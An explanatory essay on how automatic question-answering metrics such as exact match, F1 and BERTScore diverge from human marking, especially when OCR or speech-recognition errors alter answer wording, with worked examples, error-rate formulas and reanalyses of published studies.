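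Placing 64 questions and answers from NQ-Open's training set before each new question raised InstructGPT's exact match score by 21 points but its score from human markers by only 4. The model mostly learned from these examples how short an answer should be.

Automatic scores rank systems in the same order as human marking only if the systems have similar acceptance rates. DPR scored 33 points higher than InstructGPT without examples on exact match, but 13 points lower by human marking. By exact match, the two versions of InstructGPT came last and second to last of the twelve systems. By human marking, the version with examples came first, the version without them tied for fourth, and DPR fell from tenth to last.

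Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare each metric's ranking of the systems with the ranking from human marking. Tau is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1, and these figures are low mostly because of InstructGPT. For the other ten systems, the published scores give about 0.66 for exact match and 0.84 for F1. Those ten all look up passages and mostly answer briefly, so they lose marks at similar rates.

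Kamalloo and colleagues also tested seven recent systems on 444 questions from the 2002 TREC contest, whose reference answers are patterns that allow some variation in wording. Pattern matching still scored the systems 9.9 points below human marking on average, but it ranked them in the same order, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT.

Wang and colleagues' own numbers mostly don't support their conclusion that string scores and people rank systems very differently. On TriviaQA, the string score was 90 to 91% of the human score for all five systems, and the order was identical. On Natural Questions, it was 77 to 86% of the human score, and only ChatGPT-3.5 and DPR with FiD changed places. ChatGPT-3.5 was 1.3 points behind on the string score and 4.1 points ahead by human marking.

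The paper gives two sets of human scores. Human markers accepted 65.5% of GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions in one table and 70.3% in another. The lower figure fits the rest of the paper. String matching and the markers disagreed on 15.2% of those answers, so their totals can differ by at most 15.2 points, but the table with the higher figure puts them 19.6 points apart.

Even when exact match and human marking rank systems in the same order, the gaps between the systems may differ. In Bulian and colleagues' data, Luke led XLNet by 1.2 points on exact match but by only 0.1 on human marking, which is well within the margin of error.

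### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies find gaps just as large. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers from five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and accepted between 17.8% and 66.0%, depending on the model. Only about one reference answer in five matched any model's answer word for word. Exact match could therefore have scored no model above about 20%, at least 45 points below the physicians' mark for the best one.

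In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, then extracted that answer with a program and scored it. On four reading tasks, including SQuAD, they scored answers with ROUGE-L, a close relative of token F1. They compared the results with the verdicts of a large language model, which matched 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. By that standard, ROUGE-L scores were 12 to 31 points too low for the 13 models they list in detail. ROUGE-L misclassified 23 to 33% of individual answers, depending on the task.

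Some of that loss came from models not following the format. Llama-3 1B lost 24 points on the reading tasks, 18 of them because the program couldn't find a final answer. But Gemma-3 4B followed the format almost perfectly and still lost 31 points, because what it wrote after "Final answer:" was often too long to match.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about long conversations, using three prompts with different instructions for how to answer. Token F1 was 18.7 with one prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with one that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to wordiness, but changing the prompt can also change how often a model is right.

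Asking for short answers narrows the gap without closing it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, told 16 open models to give only the exact answer and showed them five examples. They scored the answers with exact match, with F1 and with a language model as judge. These are some of the averages over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a third set, WebQuestions:

| Model | EM | F1 | Judge |
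|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 48.7 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 42.4 | 53.7 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 43.7 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 32.3 | 43.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 39.7 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 3.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |

For the larger models, exact match is 12 to 21 points below the judge's score, and F1 is 3 to 10 points below. The exception is Gemma-3 270M in the last row, a tiny model that is nearly always wrong. Its F1 is higher than the judge's score because wrong answers get partial credit for words they share with the reference answer.

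The judge's errors probably make these gaps look too small. Sok and colleagues checked 200 of its verdicts on another benchmark, in four languages, and agreed with 93% of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had rejected a correct answer. Five of those answers gave only the year where the reference was a full date.

Questions that ask for a list need a different method, since no single string can cover all the acceptable answers. *ListQA* (2026) uses a judge to mark each item separately and computes precision, recall and F1 over items instead of words. People marked 3,313 items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model in the same way and agreed with the judge on 92.8% of them. The judge's F1 was slightly below the human F1 for all three models.

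Rankings again depend on whether the systems lose marks at the same rate. Exact match and the judge ordered only five of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 models in Sok and colleagues' study differently. For example, the judge placed Qwen-2.5 14B just above Gemma-3 12B, while exact match placed it 7 points below. For all but the three weakest models, exact match accepted 61 to 76% of the answers the judge marked correct. The rates for those three were lower, but they were so far behind that their places didn't change.

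Aji and Cohn (2025), in *LORAXBENCH*, report something similar for questions in Indonesian and 19 local languages. They compared a rule that looks for the reference inside the answer with marks from 1 to 5 by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found the same trend across models and languages. This is weaker evidence because no person marked the answers, and Aji and Cohn doubt that the judge is reliable in languages with little written material. The size of the gap also can't be measured from the two sets of scores, because Aji and Cohn divided the judge's marks by 5, which gives a completely wrong answer 0.2.

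Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave all 36 models the same format to follow, but the models' losses still differed. On the reading tasks, Qwen-3 8B lost 30 points and dropped seven places, while Qwen-3 4B lost 20 points and rose seven places. The shifts were even bigger on the multiple-choice tasks, which they scored with exact match. Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points there and dropped almost 18 places, nearly all of it because the extracted answer didn't match the stored one. Gemma-3 27B lost nothing and rose almost five places.

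## How does damaged text change the wording of an answer?

Most of the answers in those studies came from clean text and lost marks for their wording. Errors from scanners and speech recognisers can also lower scores, because a system can find exactly the right place in the text and still give an answer with the wrong letters in it.

*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a historical German text about a parliamentary delegation's report and a mayor called Mousson. OCR misread one letter in the word for the delegation, turning "Tagsatzungsgesandtschaft" into "Lagsatzungsgesandtschaft", and one in "Bürgermeister" (mayor), turning it into "Bürgermeistet". It also lost the spaces in "und von" and "des Standes". Asked who had read the report, a language model replied with a full German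 sentence naming "Hrn. Bürgermeistet Mousson" (Mr Mayor Mousson), repeating the misspelling.

The model spelled the delegation correctly, as the question did, but it kept the wrong letter in the mayor's title, which appeared only in the passage. Piryani and colleagues call the answer incorrect. A German reader would take "Bürgermeistet" for a typing error and know who the man was. (Strictly, the passage says only that Mousson added some remarks to the report, but that doesn't affect the scoring.)

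Suppose the reference is "Bürgermeister Mousson". Under SQuAD's script, the model's sentence has ten words and shares one with the reference, so F1 is 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. With the title spelled correctly, F1 would be 0.33. Answering in a full sentence lowers F1 more than the OCR error does, but the error halves the remaining score.

### What a system can do with a damaged word

The following shorter answers to the same question are invented examples. Each names the right man, but exact match scores them all 0.

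| What happens | Candidate | Reference | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system copies the damage | Bürgermeistet Mousson | Bürgermeister Mousson | 0.5 |
| The system repairs the damage, but the reference keeps it | Bürgermeister Mousson | Bürgermeistet Mousson | 0.5 |
| The system describes the man instead | der erste Gesandte Zürichs (Zürich's first envoy) | Bürgermeister Mousson | 0 |
| The system gives only the legible part | Mousson | Bürgermeister Mousson | 0.67 |
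| The system copies a split word | Bürger meister Mousson | Bürgermeister Mousson | 0.4 |
| The system copies two merged words | BürgermeisterMousson | Bürgermeister Mousson | 0 |

A system that extracts spans can only copy the text, and systems that write their own answers often copy it too. The result is worse when the damaged word is itself a real word. In an English passage from Piryani and colleagues' data, OCR turned "sense" into "fence". Given the corrected text, a model answered that a man had said his sense of the leg was gone. Given the damaged text, it answered "The fence of his leg is gone." That answer is nonsense, but its F1 against the clean answer would be 0.57.

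A successful repair lowers the score only when the reference came from damaged text. Piryani and colleagues generated their questions and references from corrected text, so a successful repair earns full marks there. Not all collections do this. Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025), in *Problem Solved?*, had language models extract names and dates from scanned registration forms, and one of the stored answers was "Om Saudi Arabia 1" where the form had "Kingdom Saudi Arabia". The correct answer gets an F1 of 0.57 against that reference. They also saw a few cases where a model changed an uncommon name into a more common one, which is wrong whatever the reference is.

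A system that can't read a word may describe the thing in other words or give only the part of the answer it can read. If the correct answer is "Bürgermeister Mousson", either word alone gets an F1 of 0.67, although only the surname identifies the man.

A split word or a merge of two words differs from the original by only one space, but it lowers F1 more than a misread letter does. In a five-word answer, a misread letter gives an F1 of 0.8, a split word 0.73 and a merge of two words 0.67. The German passage contains a real merge. If the reference answer were "des Standes Zürich" (of the state of Zürich), an answer copied from the damaged text would read "desStandes Zürich" and score 0.4. In the historical books that *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021) examined, splits made up 54% of the OCR errors, misread words 43% and merges only 3%. Normalisation doesn't fix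 any of these errors. It removes extra spaces between words, but not a space inside a word.

### Speech errors

OCR errors usually look like the original, while ASR errors sound like it. A speech recogniser often replaces a word with other correctly spelled words, so its mistakes are harder to spot. For *HeySQuAD*, Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023) recorded people reading SQuAD's questions aloud, transcribed the recordings and sorted the errors in 100 of them. Some were homophones, such as "sight" for "site". Others were in names and technical terms, such as "wad be" for "Wahhabi". The year 1907 came out as "ninteen and seven", and "policymakers" as "policy makers".

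If a source text contained the same errors and a system copied them as answers, all four would score 0 on both exact match and token F1. A person would accept "policy makers" and "ninteen and seven" and could probably work out "sight", but would not be able to work out "wad be".

Numbers are awkward because the same spoken amount can be written in several ways, and a recogniser outputs only one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports outputs such as "$1.2.211" from a recogniser trained to write punctuation and mark names. If the speaker had said $12,211, the two versions would still match under SQuAD's script, which deletes punctuation and turns both into "12211". They would not match under VQA's rules, which keep decimal points.

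Transcription errors often fall on the words that make up short answers. In *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting transcription, about two thirds of the differences between a speech recogniser's output and the correct transcript involved names, the written form of numbers and dates, or the boundaries of acronyms and compound words.

### Damage in the question and damage in the source

An answer usually takes its wording from the source text, so damage in the question mostly affects whether the system understands what to look for. One of Wu and colleagues' questions asks in what year the Main Building at Notre Dame was razed in a fire, but the transcript of a human speaker begins "a might yet was the main building in another name". The passage is clean and still contains the answer, "1879", so a system that works out the question gets full marks. A system that doesn't will probably give a wrong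 answer, which should score 0 even under a better scoring method.

Damage to names matters most here too, particularly when the system must first search for a passage. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) tests systems that look up documents to answer spoken questions, and attributes most of their failures to damaged names in the question.

The separation isn't perfect, because a system that answers in full sentences repeats words from the question and can repeat any errors in them. It can also copy correct spellings from the question, which is probably how the German model spelled "Tagsatzungsgesandtschaft" correctly.

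Damaged source text can affect both how a model understands a passage and how it words its answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Spoken SQuAD*, turned SQuAD's passages into synthetic speech and transcribed them with a recogniser that got 22.7% of words wrong, while leaving the questions as clean text. In one passage the recogniser wrote "harry" for "area". Asked who considers Los Angeles County to be a separate metropolitan area, a reading model answered "riverside san bernardino harry", apparently because the "who" question led it to pick a person's name. The correct answer, "United States Census Bureau", was intact in the transcript, so the model failed to understand the passage and its score of 0 is fair.

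In the other kind of failure, the model picks the right stretch of the transcript but the recogniser has misspelt the words in it. Li, Wu and colleagues expected this to be common, since most SQuAD answers are names and the recogniser's vocabulary usually lacks them. They therefore added a score that ignores spelling. It takes the stretches of audio behind the candidate answer and the reference answer, and divides the time they share by the total time they cover together.

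They also removed every question whose answer did not appear in the transcript, which left 5,351 of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set. So transcription changed the wording of about half of the answers, even though the speech was synthetic and had no background noise.

### How often does a copied answer survive?

A simple model shows why modest damage does so much harm. Suppose that a system always finds the right span and copies it letter for letter, that the reference is clean, and that each character in the text is wrong with probability c, independently of the others. The character error rate is a reasonable estimate of c.

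One character is right with probability 1 − c. An answer of L letters is intact only if all of them are right, which has probability

(1 − c)^L

This is also the copier's expected exact match score. A system that sometimes picks the wrong span will score lower.

For F1, the copied answer has the same number of words as the reference, as long as the spaces survive. F1 is then the share of words that are intact. If every word has w letters, each word is intact with probability (1 − c)^w, so the expected F1 is

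(1 − c)^w

The number of words drops out. Exact match depends on the length of the whole answer, while F1 depends only on the length of its words. For answers made of five-letter words, the formulas give:

| Character error rate c | EM, two words (L = 10) | EM, four words (L = 20) | F1, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

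If one character in twenty is wrong, a system that copies the answer perfectly from the damaged text fails exact match on 40% of ten-letter answers. If one in ten is wrong, it fails on 65% of ten-letter answers and 88% of twenty-letter answers.

Long words lower F1. "Bürgermeister Mousson" also has 20 letters, but they are split into words of 13 and 7. Its expected F1 at c = 0.05 is the average of 0.95^13 and 0.95^7, or 0.61, compared with 0.77 for four short words. At c = 0.10 it is 0.37. German will lose more than English at the same error rate because it builds long compounds.

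### Real errors come in clusters

The model wrongly assumes that errors are independent, which makes it too pessimistic. If they were independent, the share of five-letter words with at least one error would be 1 − (1 − c)^5. As a rough check, the table compares that prediction with the word error rate Piryani and colleagues measured, using the averages for each language.

| Language | Character error rate | Predicted word error rate | Measured word error rate |
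|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.125 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| French | 0.052 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| German | 0.282 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

In English and French, the errors affect fewer words than the model predicts, so several errors must often fall in the same word or on the same page. In German, they affect more words than predicted, but German words average more than five letters, and the prediction for six-letter words would be 0.86.

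OCR errors often change the number of letters in a word. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) gives the examples of "ri" read as "n" and "m" read as "iii". Correcting "iii" takes three edits, but only one word is wrong. Typing errors are more scattered, and about 80% of misspelt words are one edit away from the correct spelling.

Error rates also vary between pages. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) transcribed 175 pages of microfilm from the Uruguayan dictatorship with 17 systems, including traditional OCR programs and vision-language models, which take an image and generate text. The system with the lowest median character error rate had a median of 1.7% but a mean of 11.2%, because it transcribed a few pages very badly. For a ten-letter answer, the formula gives 0.84 with the median and 0.31 with the mean.

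In this model, for a given average error rate, a system that only copies always gets more answers intact when the errors are spread unevenly across pages. If half of the pages are perfect and the other half have c = 0.20, the average is 0.10, but the share of intact ten-letter answers is (1 + 0.11) ÷ 2, or 0.55. It would be 0.35 if every page had c = 0.10. So (1 − c)^L with an average error rate is not a strict upper limit, even for a system that only copies.

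Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, compared the effects of real and artificial errors in Greek papyri, although the task was sorting documents, not answering questions. They ran a handwriting recogniser on 373 papyri, then made artificial copies with the same number of errors scattered through the text. A program that identified the type of document scored 0.82 on the real output and 0.50 on the artificial copies. They believe the scores differ because real errors come in runs and leave more of the text intact. Tests that create noise by changing random letters may therefore exaggerate the harm.

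### Names suffer more than other words

The opposite problem is that c is an average over all words, and short answers are not typical text. In classroom recordings, *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) found that the recogniser Whisper had a word error rate of 32.3% on names and 7% on everything else. At those rates, a two-word name is transcribed correctly about 46% of the time, and two ordinary words about 86% of the time.

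The gap in accuracy between names and other words depends on the recording. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems on English messages, and every system got names right less often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 points, and only that one remained clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. On quiet recordings, no system had a clear gap. Names were only 183 of the 10,776 words, so even the 9.7-point gap added only about 0.2 points to the overall error rate. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that the names are right.

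*CHURRO* (2025), a study of models that read scanned historical documents, reports that they often confuse similar characters, such as "o" and "ø", frequently in proper names. SQuAD's script treats "o" and "ø" as different letters.

### Modern models repair text without saying so

The model also assumes that the system copies, and current language models often don't. Let p be the chance that the answer is intact in the source, and r the share of damaged answers that the system restores exactly. With clean references, a system that always finds the right span has an expected exact match score of

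p + r(1 − p)

If each character has a 5% chance of being damaged (c = 0.05), a ten-letter answer survives intact with probability p = 0.60. Against clean references, a system that repairs half of the damaged answers scores 0.80, and one that repairs 90% scores 0.96. If the references keep the damage, repairs lower the score to 1 − r(1 − p), where r is the share of damaged answers repaired. The system that repairs 90% then scores 0.64, while one that copies the text unchanged scores 1.

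A character error rate doesn't determine r, which varies with the model and the word. Gardella and colleagues told the models that accept free-form prompts to preserve the original spelling. One of them still corrected the document's misspelling "avejas" but kept another, "permamentes". A traditional OCR program mostly reproduced such words as written, with some reading errors.

Models sometimes add errors when they repair damaged text. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) tested models on eighteenth-century Russian books, and GPT-4o inserted archaic letters that were not on the page in 59% of the files. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) found that smaller language models, when told to correct OCR from old newspapers, tended to add text and raised the error rate. A short answer gives a model little context for a repair, and when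 Piryani and colleagues had a model correct its answer after reading the damaged passage, the scores mostly fell.

The most serious transcription errors leave no visible damage in the text. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compared a dedicated OCR model with a vision-language model and found that the vision-language model often turned unclear print into a plausible word. Gardella and colleagues saw vision-language models replace people's names with other people's names, and one country with another, mostly where the print was legible. A question-answering system that copies such a name gives a wrong answer that is spelled correctly. Exact match will reject that answer if the reference came from the original page, but accept it if the reference came from the same transcription.

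## How much of the drop on noisy text is the scoring method's fault?

Most studies of noisy text have a system answer the same questions from clean and damaged versions of the same documents, score both sets of answers automatically, and report the drop in score. Damage can lower the score by making the system get more answers wrong and by making the scoring method reject more correct answers, for instance because the system copied a misspelt name.

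Let A be the system's true accuracy, the share of its answers that a careful person would accept. Let s be the acceptance rate, and let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the method accepts. Then

score = A·s + (1 − A)·f

Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, so f is close to 0 and the score is roughly A·s. If s is the same on clean and noisy text, it cancels out of the comparison. Exact match could reject half of all correct answers and still give the right percentage drop. It exaggerates the harm only if s falls too, as in this invented case:

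| | Clean text | Noisy text | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Acceptance rate, s | 0.75 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Score, A·s | 0.60 | 0.432 | 28% |

If a study reports only the last row, you can't tell which of the other rows changed. The scores would be the same if accuracy had stayed at 0.80 and s had fallen to 0.54, or if s had stayed at 0.75 and accuracy had fallen by the full 28%. Testing more systems doesn't help, because each one has its own A and s.

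False acceptances make the relative drop look smaller. Suppose a looser method accepts 90% of right answers (s) and 20% of wrong ones (f) on both clean and noisy text. When accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.72, a drop of 10%, the score falls from 0.76 to 0.704, a drop of only 7.4%. The same happens with graded scores such as token F1, where s and f are the average marks of right and wrong answers.

We can expect s to fall on damaged source text, because a system that copies ten-letter answers perfectly from a text with one wrong character in twenty would pass exact match only about 60% of the time. But the split between A and s depends on what counts as correct. If a marker accepts "Bürgermeistet Mousson", the loss falls on s, and otherwise it falls on A. A historian would probably accept it, while someone feeding the answers into a database of names might not.

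### What scanned text did to six models

The Mousson example came from a German passage in MultiOCR-QA, a dataset that Piryani and colleagues built from the data of a 2019 contest on correcting OCR errors. That data pairs raw scanner output with corrected text, so researchers can ask the same question about both versions. The English passages come from the British Library, the French ones from sources that include the National Library of France, and the German ones from newspapers and early printed books. The German scans are by far the most damaged.

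They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B for each language on SQuAD or its French or German counterpart. Each copy picked out likely answers in the corrected text and wrote a question for each. This produced about 50,000 question-answer pairs, most of them German and only 875 English. Six open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mixtral, then answered every question from the corrected text and again from the raw text.

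Piryani and colleagues used exact match, containment (whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer) and BERTScore, which uses a trained language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. The table gives the smallest and largest relative drop among the six models.

| Language | Exact match | Containment | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, first version of the paper | 16–24% | 8–15% | 2–5% |
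| English, published version | 25–60% | 16–24% | 2–9% |
| French | 6–28% | 19–22% | 1–2% |
| German | 50–79% | 59–66% | 4–9% |

The English figures differ because the first version also used American newspapers, whose "corrected" text came from GPT-3.5. (The first version also prints one BERTScore as 08.42, which must be 48.42 to fit the stated drop of 3.51%.) In both versions, the estimated drop from OCR errors depends far more on the score than on the model, and for English it is somewhere between 2% and 60%.

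Some of the exact match figures rest on very few answers. On clean English text, Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.97% on exact match and 63.71% on containment in the published version, and 0.34% and 59% in the first version. The 0.97% is eight or nine of 875 questions, so a few more or fewer exact matches would greatly change the model's relative drop. Nearly everything it got right scored zero on exact match even without scanning errors.

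### Spelling or extra words?

Every answer that matches the reference exactly also contains it, provided both scores clean the text in the same way. So the exact match score equals the containment score times the share of those containing answers that have nothing else in them. Call these bare answers. Here are the figures for Gemma-2 27B, the model with the best exact match scores, with English from the first version:

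| Language | Containment, clean → raw | Exact match, clean → raw | Bare answers, clean → raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.2 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 14.8 | 36% → 30% |
| French | 52.6 → 42.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 33% → 35% |
| German | 11.6 → 4.5 | 2.7 → 0.6 | 23% → 13% |

In English, containment fell by 7.5% and the share of bare answers by 16%, which together account for the 23% drop in exact match. So most of that drop came from answers that still contained the reference, correctly spelled, along with other words. Gemma may have written longer answers when the text was damaged, or the questions it stopped getting right may have been the ones it used to answer tersely, and neither explanation has much to do with misspelt names.

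In French, by contrast, Gemma's share of bare answers rose slightly, so exact match dropped less than containment did. Noise therefore doesn't always lower the acceptance rate of exact match, at least when that rate is measured against containment.

The fall in containment is still ambiguous, because an answer with one copied misspelling fails containment just as a wrong answer does. Piryani and colleagues did not have the answers marked by hand, so A is unknown for both versions of the text.

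### Why the small BERTScore drops are not reassuring

BERTScore fell by only a few percent on noisy text, but the German results make it hard to believe that this is the models' real loss once spelling differences are discounted. On raw German text, only 4 to 7% of answers contained the reference, yet BERTScore stayed between 58 and 64, about where the better models scored on clean English.

BERTScore gives wrong answers substantial marks, so its useful range is narrow. Gemma's English score fell from 62.9 to 59.7, a drop of about 5%. If a typical wrong answer scored 50 (an invented figure), that drop would be a quarter of the way down to that level. Without knowing what wrong answers score, you can't turn a drop in BERTScore into a drop in accuracy.

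Piryani and colleagues also sorted the passages by kind of error and found that substituted characters did the most harm in English and French. They measured this with BERTScore alone, so the order of the three kinds of error is more useful than the size of the differences.

### When the references are wrong

The largest drop in the table, 79% on German exact match, is also the weakest evidence of lost accuracy. For the first version of the paper, native speakers rated 100 question-answer pairs in each language from 1 to 5. The correctness of the reference answers averaged 3.75 in English, 3.30 in French and 1.59 in German. Piryani and colleagues attributed the low German score to errors that remained in the "corrected" German text and carried over into the questions and answers. The published version omits these ratings.

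If most of the German references are wrong, a correct answer usually scores 0 whichever text the model reads. The few matches then mainly show that the answer and the reference came from the same corrected text, with the same leftover errors. A model given the raw text will match less often even if it understands the passage just as well. The score fell 79%, from 2.69 to 0.56, but I would not take that to mean the model lost four-fifths of what it knew.

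Correct references can also favour one version of a text. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) turned recordings of Korean conferences into question-answer pairs and tested how well models answered questions when they could look those pairs up. A language model had written 120 of the 163 test questions, with reference answers, after reading a transcript of each session. The references kept the transcript's wording, so the scoring favoured whichever collection shared it. Shin and Kim tried nine settings of a filter meant to exclude such questions. The more of these questions the filter let through, the further the comparison shifted toward the collections that shared the transcript's wording.

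Two language-model judges marked the answers there, so the problem remains even when the marker can recognize paraphrases. In the formula, s is higher for the text that the references came from. MultiOCR-QA's references came from the corrected text, which gives the clean condition an advantage in every language.

### Does correcting the text first help?

Archives would like to know whether to correct their scanned text before using it for question answering. In the first version of their paper, Piryani and colleagues had a model answer 513 English questions from hand-corrected passages, from the raw text of those passages, and from the raw text after Gemma-2 27B had corrected it. Among answers that contained the reference answer, the last column again shows the share that were bare.

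| Text the model read | Exact match | Containment | BERTScore | Bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by hand | 16.76 | 58.09 | 63.99 | 29% |
| Raw OCR | 9.36 | 46.20 | 58.08 | 20% |
| Raw OCR, corrected by Gemma | 12.28 | 43.08 | 59.33 | 29% |

After correction, 15 more answers matched the reference exactly, which recovered part of the loss in exact match, but 16 fewer answers contained the reference. Chance could account for either change.

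Judging by the last column, exact match rose on the text Gemma had corrected because the answers were as terse as on the hand-corrected text, but fewer of them contained the right string. Piryani and colleagues wrote in the first version that correction had raised all three scores, which their own table contradicts. For the published version, they ran the test on 500 questions in each language. In English, exact match again rose while fewer answers contained the right string, and in French and German every score fell. They now describe the benefit as limited and sometimes negative, which fits the numbers better.

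In a study of blurred photographs, the ranking of systems also depended on the score. Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, compared three systems on 7,000 questions about text in images. The system with the best exact match score, 57.5%, came last on both ANLS, a score based on how few character edits separate two answers, and a measure of similarity in meaning. Vatsi and colleagues explain that this system's answers were either fully right or far off. But its reported ANLS was 0.54, and it should be at least 0.575 if both scores clean the text alike, because every exact match scores 1 on ANLS. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two scores did not use the same strings.

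### Scoring the place instead of the spelling

Spoken answers can be scored despite misspellings by comparing when they were said, because a speech recogniser records the time of each word. Li and colleagues devised an overlap score from these times for *Spoken SQuAD*. If the reference answer runs from 10.0 to 12.0 seconds and the candidate from 10.5 to 12.5, they share 1.5 of the 2.5 seconds they cover together, so the score is 0.6.

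Li and colleagues tested five reading models, trained on clean SQuAD, on the original text and on the transcripts. Average exact match fell from 64.4 to 42.0, or 35%, and average F1 from 74.5 to 55.4, or 26%. Misspelt answers can't explain much of this, because the researchers had removed every question whose answer was missing from the transcript, so a model that found the right place could still score full marks. Retraining two of the models on transcripts raised exact match by 7 to 8 points, so part of the drop came from a lack of training on this kind of text.

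The removed questions, about half of the original set, are the ones where exact match would have rejected a perfect copy. So the 35% is a fairly clean measure of how much worse the models read, but it excludes the cases where the scoring would be at fault.

They then added white noise to the audio and scored several versions of BiDAF, an older reading model, in all three ways. These are the results for the best version:

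| Word error rate | Exact match | F1 | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7% | 45.8 | 58.7 | 0.38 |
| 44.2% | 29.7 | 44.2 | 0.30 |
| 54.8% | 20.7 | 33.9 | 0.23 |
| Drop from top to bottom | 55% | 42% | 40% |

Li and colleagues describe only one round of removing questions, before they added noise, so some answers in the noisier versions were probably misspelt. If the overlap score were a perfect measure of accuracy, exact match's acceptance rate would have fallen by about a quarter between the quietest and noisiest recordings (0.45 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.75), and F1's would have hardly fallen at all.

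The overlap score gives 0 to a system that takes the right name from a different sentence, and it marks down a short but complete answer like "monsoon trough", as F1 does. It is also harsher than F1 for the same mistake, since two equally long answers that share half their length get 0.5 on F1 and 0.33 on overlap. Nobody compared it with human marking, and it works only for systems that point to a stretch of a recording, which rules out most current language models.

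### Noise that leaves the answer's wording alone

If s falls because answers are damaged, then noise that never touches the answer should leave s roughly unchanged. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested something close to this by adding noise only to the questions. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into speech, added background noise at seven levels, transcribed the audio, and gave the transcript to a language model along with the clean passage.

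At the worst noise level, where the recogniser's character error rate was 0.50, Qwen2.5-7B's exact match fell from 0.729 on the original written questions to 0.456, and its F1 fell from 0.819 to 0.518, both drops of 37%. For the other three models, the two drops were within two percentage points of each other. In the noisiest *Spoken SQuAD* recordings, where the source was noisy, exact match fell 13 points further than F1. A damaged answer gets no credit on exact match but partial credit on F1, while a misunderstood question usually lowers both scores.

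This suggests that the 37% is close to a real loss of accuracy, although nobody marked the answers by hand. Jung and Choi also had a second model cut every response down to a short answer, so wordiness did not vary with the noise. Some of the loss comes from the speech recogniser rather than the reader. In one example it transcribed "Qing dynasty" as "first dynasty", a difference of one Korean character, so a model could answer the transcribed question correctly and still get the speaker's question wrong. A model that took the audio directly as input and contained a similar language model fell only from 0.761 on clean speech to 0.555 on noisy speech.

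Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced test passages with later Wikipedia versions that editors had tidied, expanded or vandalised. They kept only questions whose reference answers all still appeared in the new passage, so a correct answer copied from it would still match. On SQuAD, sixteen models that answer by selecting a span of the passage lost at most about 3% of their F1.

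A small average drop can hide real failures, so Wu and colleagues collected 210 passages on which at least one model had gone from right to wrong. Human annotators could still find the correct answer in 86% of them, which means that most of these failures were not caused by passages that had become unanswerable. The annotators judged whether the questions could be answered, not whether the models' answers were correct. To reduce the risk of rejecting correct answers, Wu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if its F1 was 0 or the model had called the question unanswerable, but a synonym can still score 0.

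The researchers scored chat models by containment because their answers were too long for F1, and tested them on harder questions, chosen because simpler models had failed them. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2 to 85.9 on one such set. *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, the 2026 version of the work, reports drops of up to 28% for language models on the hard sets, where human performance stayed stable. Selecting hard questions makes these drops larger than a typical reader of edited Wikipedia pages would see, but it doesn't mean the drops are an artefact of spelling.

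Multiple choice goes further and avoids differences in wording altogether, because the system only picks an option. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) used three multiple-choice tests to measure the effect of Japanese typing mistakes. But with four options, a system that doesn't know the answer still guesses right a quarter of the time, so f is 0.25. If the share of questions it knows the answer to falls from 0.80 to 0.72, its score falls from 0.85 to 0.79, and the relative drop looks like 7% instead of 10%.

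### Studies that use people or judges

Direct evidence about s on damaged text is scarce, but Colakoglu and colleagues have some from scanned forms. They checked by hand the answers that exact match had rejected and a looser rule had accepted, 91 for a rule that tolerates small spelling differences and 37 for containment. Nearly all were correct, and some differed from the reference only by OCR errors, so scanning does cause false rejections. But there was no clean version of the same forms to compare with, and the check could not find correct answers that the looser rules had also rejected.

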